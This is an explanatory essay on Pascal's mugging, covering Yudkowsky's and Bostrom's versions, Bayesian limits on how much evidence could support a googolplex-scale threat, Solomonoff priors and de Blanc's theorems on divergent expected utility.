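# Could any evidence convince you that a stranger will torture a googolplex people?

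## The threat, the number and the rule for changing one's mind

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory and epistemology about tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. In its torture version, a stranger, called the mugger, stops someone in the street and asks for five dollars. The mugger threatens to use powers from outside our world to torture a googolplex people if the person refuses, but shows no weapon and offers no proof. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol, and a googol is 10 to the power 100.

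The puzzle is better known as a problem about choice. The listener's credence in the mugger's story, meaning their degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), is presumably tiny. But when it is multiplied by a googolplex victims, the result still seems to outweigh five dollars. The puzzle also raises a question about belief. If the mugger produced good evidence, could any amount of it convince a listener who reasons by the rules of probability that the mugger can torture a googolplex people and will do so unless the listener pays?

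### Three muggers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, coined the name in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal’s Mugging*. Yudkowsky's stranger wants five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this story, our world is a program running on somebody's computer, and the mugger has access to the machine. In the arrow notation, which is used for very fast growth, 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers, and 3^^^^3 repeats that kind of jump once more. Yudkowsky worried at the time that an AI that computed every probability and acted on the total would lack the instinct that makes a person laugh the mugger off. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer and put the question to the blog's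 readers.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, brought the problem to a philosophy journal as a three-page dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, to hand over his wallet now in return for a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal allows perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would come back with ten times the money, but a much smaller chance for 2,000 times the money, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. His credence falls as the promise grows. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal gives a single figure, one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger can now raise the promise without lowering the credence. He promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which at those odds come to 100 days on average, while the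 wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal cannot fault the mathematics and hands the wallet over.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with *Pascal's Muggle*. He reduced the number to a googolplex, partly because he had seen people online mistake a figure written in arrow notation for about a billion. Instead of making a threat, the mugger now offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The listener declines, putting the chance of having so great an effect on the world at around one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes with galaxies inside them, and a gap opens in the sky, showing the mugger at a keyboard, while people in the next street scream. The listener still declines. The mugger asks whether rearranging the planets, with observatories to confirm it, would help, and the listener answers that nothing would.

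From here on, the mugger threatens torture instead of the killing threatened in 2007, and the number is the googolplex of 2013. The arithmetic is the same for a threat and an offer, because in both cases five dollars affects a googolplex people if the mugger is truthful and no one if the mugger is lying. Preventing a person's torture may be worth more or less than saving a life, but no ratio between the two that anyone would defend would noticeably change a number as large as a googolplex.

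### The size of a googolplex

A googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol (10^100) zeros. Kasner and Newman (1940), in *Mathematics and the Imagination*, remarked that there would not be room to write it even if one travelled to the farthest star, putting down a zero every inch of the way. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so writing one zero on each atom would require 10^20 universes of that size. Counting a googolplex people would be a far larger task than writing the number down.

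A googolplex is still small compared with the number in the 2007 threat, since a tower of just five threes exceeds a googolplex. But "ten to the power of a googol" takes about two seconds to say, and a short computer program can specify the number exactly. The mugger's threat is persuasive because such a short description can specify such a huge quantity. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its description, so the size of the number hardly lowers the claim's starting probability.

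Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's figure of a thousand quadrillion, or 10^18, was too small to cause real trouble. He was willing to put the chance that a random person runs our world as a simulation below one in 10^18, and with a credence that low, Pascal would keep his wallet. Justifying a credence below one in a googolplex is much harder.

### Why a tiny credence seems to oblige payment

The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. The standard theory tells people to choose the act with the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates expected value with a coin toss that costs a dollar to enter and pays three dollars on heads. The player is equally likely to gain two dollars or lose one, so the game is worth half a dollar on average, and the theory recommends playing. According to the encyclopedia's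 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this theory is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, though infinite or unbounded value is one of four major challenges to it.

For the mugger's listener the sum is short. Let p be the credence in the claim, and suppose that one person's torture is as bad as the loss of L dollars. Paying costs five dollars. Refusing has an expected cost of

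p × L × 10^(10^100) dollars.

Even if p is one in a googol, the expected number of victims is 10^(10^100 − 100), and subtracting one hundred from an exponent of a googol makes no practical difference. Yudkowsky made the same point about the 2007 number, 3^^^^3. If you multiply it by a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1, the product is still pretty much 3^^^^3. The choice of L hardly matters either, because raising it from a thousand dollars to a billion changes the exponent by only six.

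Refusing has the lower expected cost only when p is less than 5 / (L × a googolplex). To justify keeping the five dollars on grounds of improbability alone, a listener who calculates this way needs a credence of roughly one in a googolplex or less. Even one in a trillion trillion is too high. One proposal, the leverage penalty, produces a small enough credence by lowering the starting probability in proportion to the number of people the listener could affect.

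Pascal's original wager is similar but uses an infinite reward. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so the argument works however unlikely God's existence is. The infinite reward also creates problems, because rival gods can offer one too, and there is no obvious way to rank one infinite expectation above another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has an infinite expectation. The wager therefore gives no reason to prefer outright belief to the coin toss.

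None of this helps against the mugger, because half of a googolplex is less than a googolplex. If the expected-value calculation is right, tossing a coin to decide whether to hand over the five dollars is worse than paying. When Bostrom's Pascal wonders whether he has been confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that the powers involved are "strictly finite". But because the number is finite, some positive credences are low enough to justify refusing, whereas no ordinary positive credence is low enough when the reward is infinite. The dispute is over whether a reasonable person may hold such a low credence and what happens to that person when evidence arrives.

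### Bayes' rule, in odds and in bits

Bayes' rule governs how a credence should move when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5, to borrow a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a 7/12 chance of winning. The rule is then a single multiplication:

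posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior is the listener's credence before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is their credence after seeing it. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

*Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of screening blood donors for HIV. About one in 100,000 donors in the group has HIV, and a positive test is 500 times as likely for an infected donor as for a healthy one. A positive result raises the odds of infection from about 1:100,000 to about 1:200, so the donor is still very probably healthy despite the strong evidence.

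Likelihood ratios multiply, so we can conveniently count them in doublings. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, and n bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power n. The HIV test supplies about nine bits, but it would take nearly seventeen to raise the prior to even odds.

Ordinary evidence can easily overcome long odds against a hypothesis. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 20 times and writes down the results for another person to read. Before the first toss, any particular sequence has a probability of one in 1,048,576. Assume that the record is accurate 999 times in 1,000, and that when it is wrong, it is equally likely to show any of the incorrect sequences. If the sequence on the paper is the true one, the probability of reading it there is 0.999. If it is not, the probability is one in 1,000 that the record contains an error, multiplied by one in 1,048,575 that the error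 produces this particular sequence. The likelihood ratio is therefore a little over a billion to one, or about 30 bits. Twenty of those bits move the reader's odds from a million to one against the sequence to even, and the other ten move them to 999 to 1 in favour.

Evidence just strong enough to offset the prior odds against a claim leaves it at fifty-fifty. In the lottery described in Read the Sequences' *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, which has 131,115,985 possible combinations, about 27 bits of evidence give an even chance of having picked out the winner, and 34 bits are enough to be more than 99 percent sure. People collect evidence on this scale all the time. Xu, in *strong evidence is common*, gives the example of a stranger who says his name is Mark Xu. The prior odds of anyone having that name are perhaps one to a million, yet a listener would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his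 driving licence shows the same name, so hearing him say it supplied about 24 bits.

The claim about a googolplex people requires the same calculation with a different prior. Raising the odds by a factor of ten takes about 3.32 bits of evidence, because 2 to the power 3.32 is about 10. A prior of one in a googol would therefore need about 332 bits to reach even odds, which is as much information as the results of 332 coin tosses contain. A googolplex is the product of a googol tens, so a prior of one in a googolplex would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits. After that, only seven more bits would take the listener past 99 percent.

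A prior of one in a googolplex is greater than zero. If it were zero, no evidence could raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, which *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) states as a ban on assigning probability 0 or 1 to any empirical hypothesis. The listener in Yudkowsky's alley follows this rule, so in principle enough evidence would convince them. Whether such evidence could exist depends on the evidence limit, the largest likelihood ratio that any experience open to the listener could have.

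### Powers, number, payment

"Do you believe the mugger?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the mugger has strange powers at all. The second is whether the mugger can and will torture a googolplex people if not paid. The third is whether the listener should pay.

A yes to the second question implies a yes to the first, but not the reverse. After the sky opens, Yudkowsky's listener in *Pascal’s Muggle* grants that the mugger may well be a "Matrix Lord", one of the beings who run our world as a simulation, but remains absolutely confident that the fate of a googolplex people does not depend on the five dollars. This combination is less perverse than it sounds, because a being who could tear open the sky but torture only a billion people would give the same demonstration.

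Answering the first two questions doesn't settle the third, whether to pay, either. Someone who thinks the mugger is almost certainly a fraud may still pay, solely because of the expected-value calculation. If the burning sky fully convinced someone of the threat, including the number, they could still refuse, for instance because they have a policy of never giving in to threats.

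## The limit on what evidence can do, and the dilemma that follows

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a portal opens in the sky and the listener still won't pay the mugger, because "the chance of all my neurons spontaneously rearranging themselves" to fake the evidence would always be higher than one in a googolplex. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the experience if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The first probability cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of a googolplex would require the second to be one in a googolplex or less. But people dream, hallucinate and misremember, and a faulty brain could enter the state that goes with any given experience even if there were no portal or mugger. The probability of the experience if the claim is false is therefore never zero, and the limit on the evidence depends on how small it can get.

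### A brain that produces static

The most favourable case for the evidence is a brain whose faults are completely random. Suppose an experience contains B bits of information, so that there are 2^B possible experiences of that length. Suppose also that the listener's brain or senses fail with probability e, and that a failure produces each of those experiences equally often, like static on a screen. The chance that a failure produces this particular experience is then e / 2^B. Even if nothing else could produce it when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio is at most

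2^B / e.

The evidence can amount to at most B + log₂(1/e) bits. A brain that fails one time in a trillion adds only about 40 bits, the same as 40 more bits of experience. To reach a googolplex through reliability alone, the listener would have to put the chance of a fault at around one in a googolplex, and nobody can justify that much confidence in their own brain.

That leaves B. Yudkowsky's listener estimates that the eyes send the brain about a hundred megabits a second, of which about one megabit gets through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station on the way to the visual cortex. A century lasts about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so roughly 3 × 10^15 bits would get through in that time. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes 3.3 × 10^100 bits, so the listener would have to watch for about 10^87 years.

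Estimates of the brain's intake vary enormously depending on where one measures it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the intake of the senses at about 10^9 bits a second and a whole person's information throughput at about 10 bits a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains the larger figure by noting that one eye has 6 million cones, the receptors for colour vision, and that each passes on about 270 bits a second. *The restless brain* reports that most of the visual signal is lost as it travels inward.

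| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Bits in a century | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10^10 | 3 × 10^19 | *The restless brain* |
| Sensory receptors | 10^9 | 3 × 10^18 | Zheng and Meister |
| Signal leaving the retina | 10^6 | 3 × 10^15 | *The restless brain* |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | 3 × 10^13 | *The restless brain* |
| Conscious awareness | 100 or less | 3 × 10^11 or less | *The restless brain* |
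| Human throughput | 10 | 3 × 10^10 | Zheng and Meister |

Even the top row falls short by a factor of about 10^81, so the choice of row doesn't matter here, though it would matter a great deal for an ordinary question about perception.

Yudkowsky allows a looser ceiling, a ratio of 10^(10^26) to 1 "at the absurdly most". This assumes a megabit a second for a century and at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. If errors occur independently, faking a stream that differs from reality in every bit takes 3 × 10^15 errors, each of which lowers the probability by at most a factor of a trillion. The ratio is then at most about 10^(4 × 10^16), far below Yudkowsky's round figure. Even his figure is tiny compared with a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100).

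Physics offers a separate check on the remark about neurons. A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms when particles come together by chance into a working brain, complete with false memories. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that in a universe like ours this would happen at a rate of roughly one in 10^(10^66), which is so small that it makes no difference whether the unit of time is a second or the age of the universe. For hypothetical universes that expand much faster than ours, *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) gives a rate of about one in 10^(10^51) for a brain built like a human one, and one in 10^(10^85) for an entire solar system with its inhabitants. All of these are vastly more probable than one in a googolplex.

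Carroll doubts that our universe produces such brains, and argues that nobody could justifiably believe a theory on which most observers are such brains, since the theory would discredit the observations that support it. But the listener doesn't have to believe that our universe produces them. A credence of one in a trillion is enough, because dividing one in 10^(10^66) by a trillion leaves it practically unchanged.

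### Delusions are coherent

The static model greatly overstates the strength of the evidence. Almost all of the 2^B possible experiences are meaningless noise, but real faults of the mind tend to produce coherent scenes. A single delusion can produce the robes, the blue fire and the screaming neighbours together, and then keep adding details that fit.

Suppose the mugger predicts that the listener's own coin will land heads a thousand times in a row, and it does. If a truthful mugger would be certain to succeed and luck were the only alternative, the likelihood ratio would be 2^1000, or about 10^301 to 1. Now suppose there is one chance in a trillion that the listener is having a delusion in which such a run occurs. The experience then has a probability of at least one in a trillion even if the claim is false, so the ratio cannot exceed a trillion. It reaches about a million after 20 tosses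 and about half a trillion after 40, and the remaining 960 tosses do not quite double it. Calling in witnesses or observatories would not remove this limit, because a delusion can include their reports.

Marcello Herreshoff gave an everyday example of this limit in a discussion of Xu's essay on strong evidence. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged driving licence, no amount of looking at licences can make anyone more than 99.9 percent sure of a stranger's name.

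Most of the detail in a spectacular scene is also irrelevant. The evidence could reach the ceiling of 2^B / e only if the claim predicted the experience bit by bit, and the claim that the mugger can torture a googolplex people does not predict the outline of each flame or the pitch of each scream. Those details are about equally improbable whether the claim is true or false, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio. Hours of high-definition video of a burning sky might contain only a few dozen bits that bear on the claim.

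A limit of 10^20, or about 66 bits, is generous for a human being. About 10^11 people have ever lived, by Carroll's round figure, and at no more than 30,000 days each, that makes at most 3 × 10^15 days in total. If the chance of the relevant delusion on any given day were one in 10^20, we would expect it less than once in 30,000 repetitions of human history, and delusions of cosmic importance are surely more common than that.

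### Why strong evidence is common elsewhere

This limit may seem hard to reconcile with how easily people gather strong evidence in daily life. Xu's stranger supplied 24 bits of evidence by giving a name, and a written record of 20 coin tosses supplied about 30. If that record can overcome odds of a million to one, perhaps a burning sky could overcome much longer odds.

The coin record is a case of the static formula. If B is 20 and e is one in a thousand, 2^B / e is about a billion, the ratio found for the record earlier. The ratio is so large because a mistaken record could show any of over a million other sequences, and hardly any mistakes would produce this particular one. Names work similarly, since people who are not called Mark Xu nearly always give some other name. The number of alternatives makes both the prior low and the ratio high, which is why the evidence gets stronger as the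 claim gets less probable.

People constantly come to believe very improbable things just by seeing them. A commenter on Xu's essay imagines a passenger waking up on a bus. Before they open their eyes, the exact scene in front of them has a credence of practically zero, and a moment later they see it and believe it.

This doesn't help the mugger. A coin toss supplies one bit, so matching a prior of one in a googolplex would take 3.3 × 10^100 tosses, and the listener would have to read them all. The bigger problem is that errors about the mugger's claim are not spread evenly over a googolplex of alternatives.

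The philosopher William MacAskill, whom the same commenter quotes, distinguishes between claims that are unlikely and claims that are fishy. A shuffled pack of cards has about one chance in 10^68 of landing in any particular order. If the order looks random, we believe what we see, because no rival explanation would have led us to expect that order. Perfect order, suit by suit, is just as unlikely, but it makes us suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. The passenger on the bus would likewise begin to doubt what they saw if the other seats held lookalikes of dead American presidents.

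The mugger's claim is fishy in this sense. Someone who is deluded or lying does not pick a story at random from a googolplex of possible stories, and a story in which countless lives depend on what the listener does next is a fairly natural choice. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu, illustrates the point with a person who answers "no" when asked whether they are evil. The answer is worth about one bit of evidence at most, because evil people would also say no.

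### How much a brain or a universe could hold

A short life is not the only obstacle. An immortal listener could take in enough data in 10^87 years, but would still have to act on what their brain holds when they decide. They wouldn't need to remember every observation, since a running total of the odds takes up very little space. But a brain that wrongly remembers the total may be in exactly the same state as one that counted correctly. If a brain has 2^C possible states, and a fault of probability e puts it into any of them equally often, then the likelihood ratio for any state, including one with memories of 10^87 years of observation, is at most 2^C / e.

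*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an upper bound on the brain's storage that multiplies about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, by about 5 bits each, which gives 5 × 10^14 bits. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* estimates 10^15 to 10^16 bits by allowing each synapse to connect to any of 10^11 neurons. It also estimates that a century of high-definition video on several screens takes about 10^16 bits.

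These figures cover only the information that seems to matter for thought. The Bekenstein bound, a limit from physics, applies to any object whatever its design. It caps the number of bits at

2π × radius × energy / (ħ × c × ln 2),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light and the energy includes the energy equivalent of the object's mass. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms with a radius of about 7 centimetres, the cap is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. That is far more than any brain uses, and it still falls short of the requirement by a factor of about 10^58.

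Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the matter and energy in the observable universe could register about 10^90 bits, or about 10^120 if gravity can store information too. By these estimates, the universe could register the 3.3 × 10^100 bits needed for a googolplex only if gravity can store information.

Estimates of the universe's entropy, like Lloyd's larger number, exceed what a googolplex requires. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could have, and one unit, written k, corresponds to about 1.44 bits. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) puts the total for the observable universe at 3.1 × 10^104 k, with supermassive black holes the largest contributor. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives about 1.8 × 10^103 k for those black holes, several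 hundred times what a googolplex requires. It also gives 3 × 10^122 k for the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light sent out now will never reach us, assuming dark energy stays constant forever.

It may not be possible to use this capacity as memory. Lloyd warns that an accurate figure must wait for a full quantum theory of gravity, and *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* leaves open whether a black hole could use much of its entropy to process information. So no human being, and no machine that stores information only in the matter and energy of the observable universe, could hold enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. Physicists don't yet know whether an observer that stored information in gravity could.

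The 2007 threat involved 3^^^^3 people, too many for even 10^122 bits of evidence to make it credible. That many bits allow a likelihood ratio of only about 10^(10^122), and a tower of five threes, which is far smaller than 3^^^^3, already exceeds that. A mugger with powers from outside our world could perhaps give the listener a bigger mind, free of these bounds. But a listener who merely felt that their mind had grown, while still having an ordinary brain, would have no more evidence than before.

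### From imagined evidence to a present belief

Because there is a limit, R, on what evidence can do, we can infer something about what the listener already believes from what evidence would lead them to believe. Here, evidence convinces the listener if it brings the claim to at least even odds.

1. Suppose some experience the listener could have would convince them.
2. By Bayes' rule, evidence can multiply the prior odds by R at most, so those odds must already be at least 1/R.
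3. With R at 10^20, the listener's credence in the claim is at least about 10^-20 before the mugger has shown them anything. If they refuse to pay, the expected number of victims is at least 10^(10^100 − 20).
4. A listener who maximises expected value and counts every victim equally must therefore hand over the five dollars now.
5. Now suppose instead that the listener's credence is low enough for the same calculation to favour refusing. It is then roughly one in a googolplex or less, and the best possible evidence can raise the odds only to about 10^20 in a googolplex. Nothing will ever convince this listener.

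Between these two cases there is a huge range of priors that are too low for persuasion and much too high for refusal:

| Prior credence, with R at 10^20 | Could evidence convince the listener? | Does expected value favour paying now? |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | Yes | Yes |
| One in 10^50 | No | Yes |
| One in 10^(10^26) | No | Yes |
| One in a googolplex squared | No | No |

No prior gives "yes" in the middle column and "no" in the last. Yet most people would want that combination, since they would keep their money today and expect to reconsider if the planets moved.

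A different value for R would not change this. With Yudkowsky's ceiling of 10^(10^26), the expected number of victims is still at least about 10^(10^100 − 10^26), an exponent only one part in 10^74 below a googol. A listener could refuse now and still be open to persuasion only if R were close to a googolplex.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger uses this argument, called "the method of imaginary updates", to demand payment without producing any evidence. The listener has admitted that seeing a hole open in the sky would make them take the offer seriously. The mugger replies that no such evidence could have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), so the listener must already give the offer a probability of at least one in 10^(10^26), which is enough to justify paying if the stakes are large enough. Yudkowsky's listener still refuses, arguing that actually seeing the sky open would give them reason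 to revise the prior itself.

Philosophers call it recklessness, or fanaticism, to let a tiny chance of a vast outcome outweigh a modest certainty. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the opposite response "dogmatic": being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The post defends dogmatism as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, while granting that it would not rule out every long-shot gamble. The drawback, as the proof shows, is that a credence low enough to justify keeping the wallet must stay that low whatever evidence the mugger could show.

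Some answers to the mugger keep the whole argument and accept one of its two outcomes. A reasoner with a simplicity prior can be open to persuasion but owes the five dollars, while one with a leverage penalty can refuse the bare threat but will never be convinced. Anyone who wants to avoid both outcomes has to reject at least one of these premises:

- The listener's credences are coherent, and evidence changes them only through Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky's listener gives this up by going back to revise the prior.
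- The evidence limit is far below a googolplex. For a human listener this is the hardest premise to deny.
- The listener should maximise expected value however small the probabilities are. People who think it reasonable to ignore sufficiently tiny chances disagree.
- Twice as many victims are always twice as bad. On a scale of value with an upper bound, the badness of the threat stops growing long before a googolplex.
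- Paying makes torture less likely on balance. The calculation counts the chance that five dollars will save a googolplex people and leaves out the chance that handing it over will do comparable harm. Yudkowsky replies that the two chances would have to match to an absurd number of decimal places to cancel out.

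## If simple claims deserve some credence, evidence can persuade

The case for answering yes starts with the prior. The best-developed theory of priors gives the mugger's claim a starting credence far above one in a googolplex. A listener who started at one in a googolplex would never believe the mugger. The theory, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s, gives a hypothesis more credence the shorter its shortest description, and a googolplex has a very short description.

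### Hypotheses as programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. As *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* points out, a short program can print a million 1s and stop, so a string of a million 1s has low complexity. But the shortest program that outputs a typical record of a million coin tosses contains more or less the whole record, so the record's complexity is around a million bits.

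Solomonoff's prior treats a hypothesis as a program that generates the observations people would make if the hypothesis were true. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains the probabilities by imagining a computer that reads its program one bit at a time, with each bit chosen by a coin toss. The chance that the tosses produce a particular ten-bit program is one in 2^10, and every further bit halves it. In the languages used for this purpose, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so two programs can never both come up, and the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. A hypothesis with complexity K gets a prior of about 2^-K, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes as "a rigorous form of Occam's razor".

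Other priors also favour simplicity, but this one has a strong guarantee. Up to a constant factor, it gives every object at least as much probability as any computable rival does, so a person who starts from it never ends up more than a fixed number of bits behind someone with a better prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the prior of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward, and reports that no other agent has a higher expected reward. But that result weights environments by the same prior, so it can't show that the prior is the right one.

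No program can compute K for every object, and K depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, but that could be hundreds of bits for any one claim.

### A claim that costs a thousand bits

In the programming language Python, `10**10**100` means a googolplex. The expression has eleven characters, or 88 bits at eight bits each. Most numbers of about that size have no pattern that a short program could use, so the shortest program for one of them is about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long.

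The rest of the claim takes more bits to specify than the number does. The laws of physics and the history of our world add no extra bits, since the hypothesis that the mugger is lying needs them too. The extra bits describe the mugger's own world and motives. Yudkowsky remarks in *Pascal's Mugging* that powers from outside the Matrix are "easier said than done". The program has to describe an outer world capable of enormous computations, run our world inside it, and put a mugger in our street who is in touch with an operator outside. It also has to give somebody out there a reason to want five dollars. Nobody has written such a program, so a figure of hundreds or thousands of bits is a guess.

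Suppose the extra length is 1,000 bits. The prior odds are then 1 to 2^1000, or about one in 10^301, and each bit of evidence cancels one bit of length.

| Bits of evidence | Odds on the claim | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10^301 | Practically zero |
| 66 | 1 to 10^281 | Practically zero |
| 990 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1 percent |
| 1,000 | Even | 50 percent |
| 1,007 | 128 to 1 | 99.2 percent |

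A thousand bits is far less than the 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence needed to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. Zheng and Meister estimate human throughput at 10 bits a second, so a listener could take in a thousand bits within two minutes if every bit were relevant to the claim.

But if delusions cap the likelihood ratio at 10^20, the listener gets no further than the second row of the table. A person can then come to believe the claim only if it takes fewer than about 66 bits to describe. If it takes 50 bits, the best possible evidence would leave odds of tens of thousands to one in its favour.

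Someone could still defend the answer yes. One detailed story might take a thousand bits to specify, but the claim would be true in many different worlds with many different muggers, and their probabilities add up. The claim might also be shorter (or longer) in a different programming language. And an observer much less prone to delusion than a human being might be able to collect the full 1,000 bits of evidence. The number of victims makes little difference, because the Python expression would be only 32 bits shorter if the mugger threatened a googol people instead of a googolplex.

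### Stakes that outgrow their descriptions

Large numbers with short descriptions cause trouble when the listener has to decide whether to pay. A listener who gives the claim a probability of one in 10^301, considers it alone and maximises expected value still has to pay before seeing any evidence. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* distinguishes priors whose probabilities shrink more slowly than the stakes grow from priors whose probabilities shrink at least as fast. Solomonoff's prior is the first kind, and against a prior like that, a mugger whose first threat fails can always succeed by naming a bigger number.

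The problem arises even if no mugger turns up. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft note, describes a program that reproduces everything a person has observed so far from a stored list and then simulates one long, happy human life m^^^m times, in the arrow notation of the 2007 threat. Because the observations are stored in the program, none of them counts against it. Its length is a constant, C, plus about log₂ m bits to write down m. Its prior is therefore about 2^-C / m, and it adds

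2^-C × (m^^^m) / m

to the expected number of happy lives.

C is huge because it includes a lifetime of observations. For m = 1 and m = 2, m^^^m is only 1 and 4, so these programs add almost nothing. For m = 3, it is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high, and dividing that by 3 and by 2^C makes no noticeable difference. The next term is incomparably larger, and the total grows without limit. The note assumes that a thousand identical happy lives are worth a thousand times as much as one, which some people would deny.

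Almost anything a person does could make hypotheses like these slightly more or less relevant. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of typing QWERTYUIOP, which could conceivably set off immense suffering in some outer world. The commenter types it anyway, reasoning that it could just as easily prevent suffering, but this argument works only if the two chances are exactly equal.

Yudkowsky first worried about an AI built on a workable approximation to Solomonoff's prior. Any tiny difference between such chances would decide everything the AI did. A penalty on hypotheses that need a lot of computing would prevent this, but Yudkowsky doubted that such hypotheses really are less likely, because the same penalty would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

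### De Blanc's theorem

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the trouble is general. The environment in the proof is a function: the agent puts in an action, coded as a whole number, and gets back a result, also coded as a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many actions and is wondering about a new one. There are three assumptions:

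- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. Given a hypothesis's position in a list of all programs, a computer can work out a positive number that its probability is sure to equal or exceed. Solomonoff's prior has such a floor, because the length of any program for a hypothesis gives one.
- Utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some computable function that is unbounded too.

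The proof relies on a very fast-growing function, B. All programs can be put in a numbered list, and we let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n programs, ignoring those that never stop. No computable function stays above B from some point on. Suppose one did. Adding a large enough constant to it would give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. A program can be written to use its own position in the list, so some program, at position p, computes F(p) and outputs it. But that program is one of the first p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being above B everywhere.

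De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen, and for the new action it gives a result whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The conversion is mechanical, so the floor on the hypothesis's probability remains computable, and so does 1 divided by the floor. B exceeds 1 divided by the floor infinitely often. Each time, some hypothesis has a utility larger, in absolute value, than 1 divided by its probability, so the product of its utility and probability is at least 1 or at most −1. A series with infinitely many such terms can't converge. So for a computable utility function, expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

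A second paper by de Blanc, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), applies the argument to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and cares about the whole sequence of its perceptions. If utility has no upper bound, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower bound, the expected utility is always undefined.

When a series contains endless huge gains and endless huge losses, its total can rise or fall without limit depending on the order in which they are added. Its expectation is then undefined, which is different from being very large. The calculation in favour of paying the mugger considered only the mugger's claim. Once the listener includes all the other hypotheses that a simplicity prior allows, paying and refusing may both lack a defined expected utility. A simplicity prior may therefore leave the listener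 unable to choose by comparing expected utilities, instead of giving a reason to pay the five dollars.

de Blanc lists four ways out:

- *Bound the utility function.* De Blanc thinks this may be the simplest approach, since it guarantees convergence.
- *Use an uncomputable utility function.* An agent that valued the Kolmogorov complexity of its perceptions would have unbounded utility and finite expectations, though it's hard to see why anyone would want that.
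- *Consider fewer hypotheses.* Perhaps an agent needn't take every computable environment seriously.
- *Let utility depend on something other than perceptions.* De Blanc calls the assumption that it depends on perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, because it is like caring about one's perception of one's family and not about the family.

The last of these matters most for the mugger, whose victims live outside our world, where the listener will never perceive them. The 2009 theorem doesn't cover a listener who cares about such people, but the program with the stored observations causes the same divergence for that listener, since nobody else needs to perceive the happy lives in it. A commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a more general reason to expect divergence. In a St Petersburg game, a player has a half chance of winning 2, a quarter chance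 of winning 4, and so on, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A short program can pick a level of utility with those odds and then search for an outcome at least that good, so a simplicity prior gives such games a non-negligible probability.

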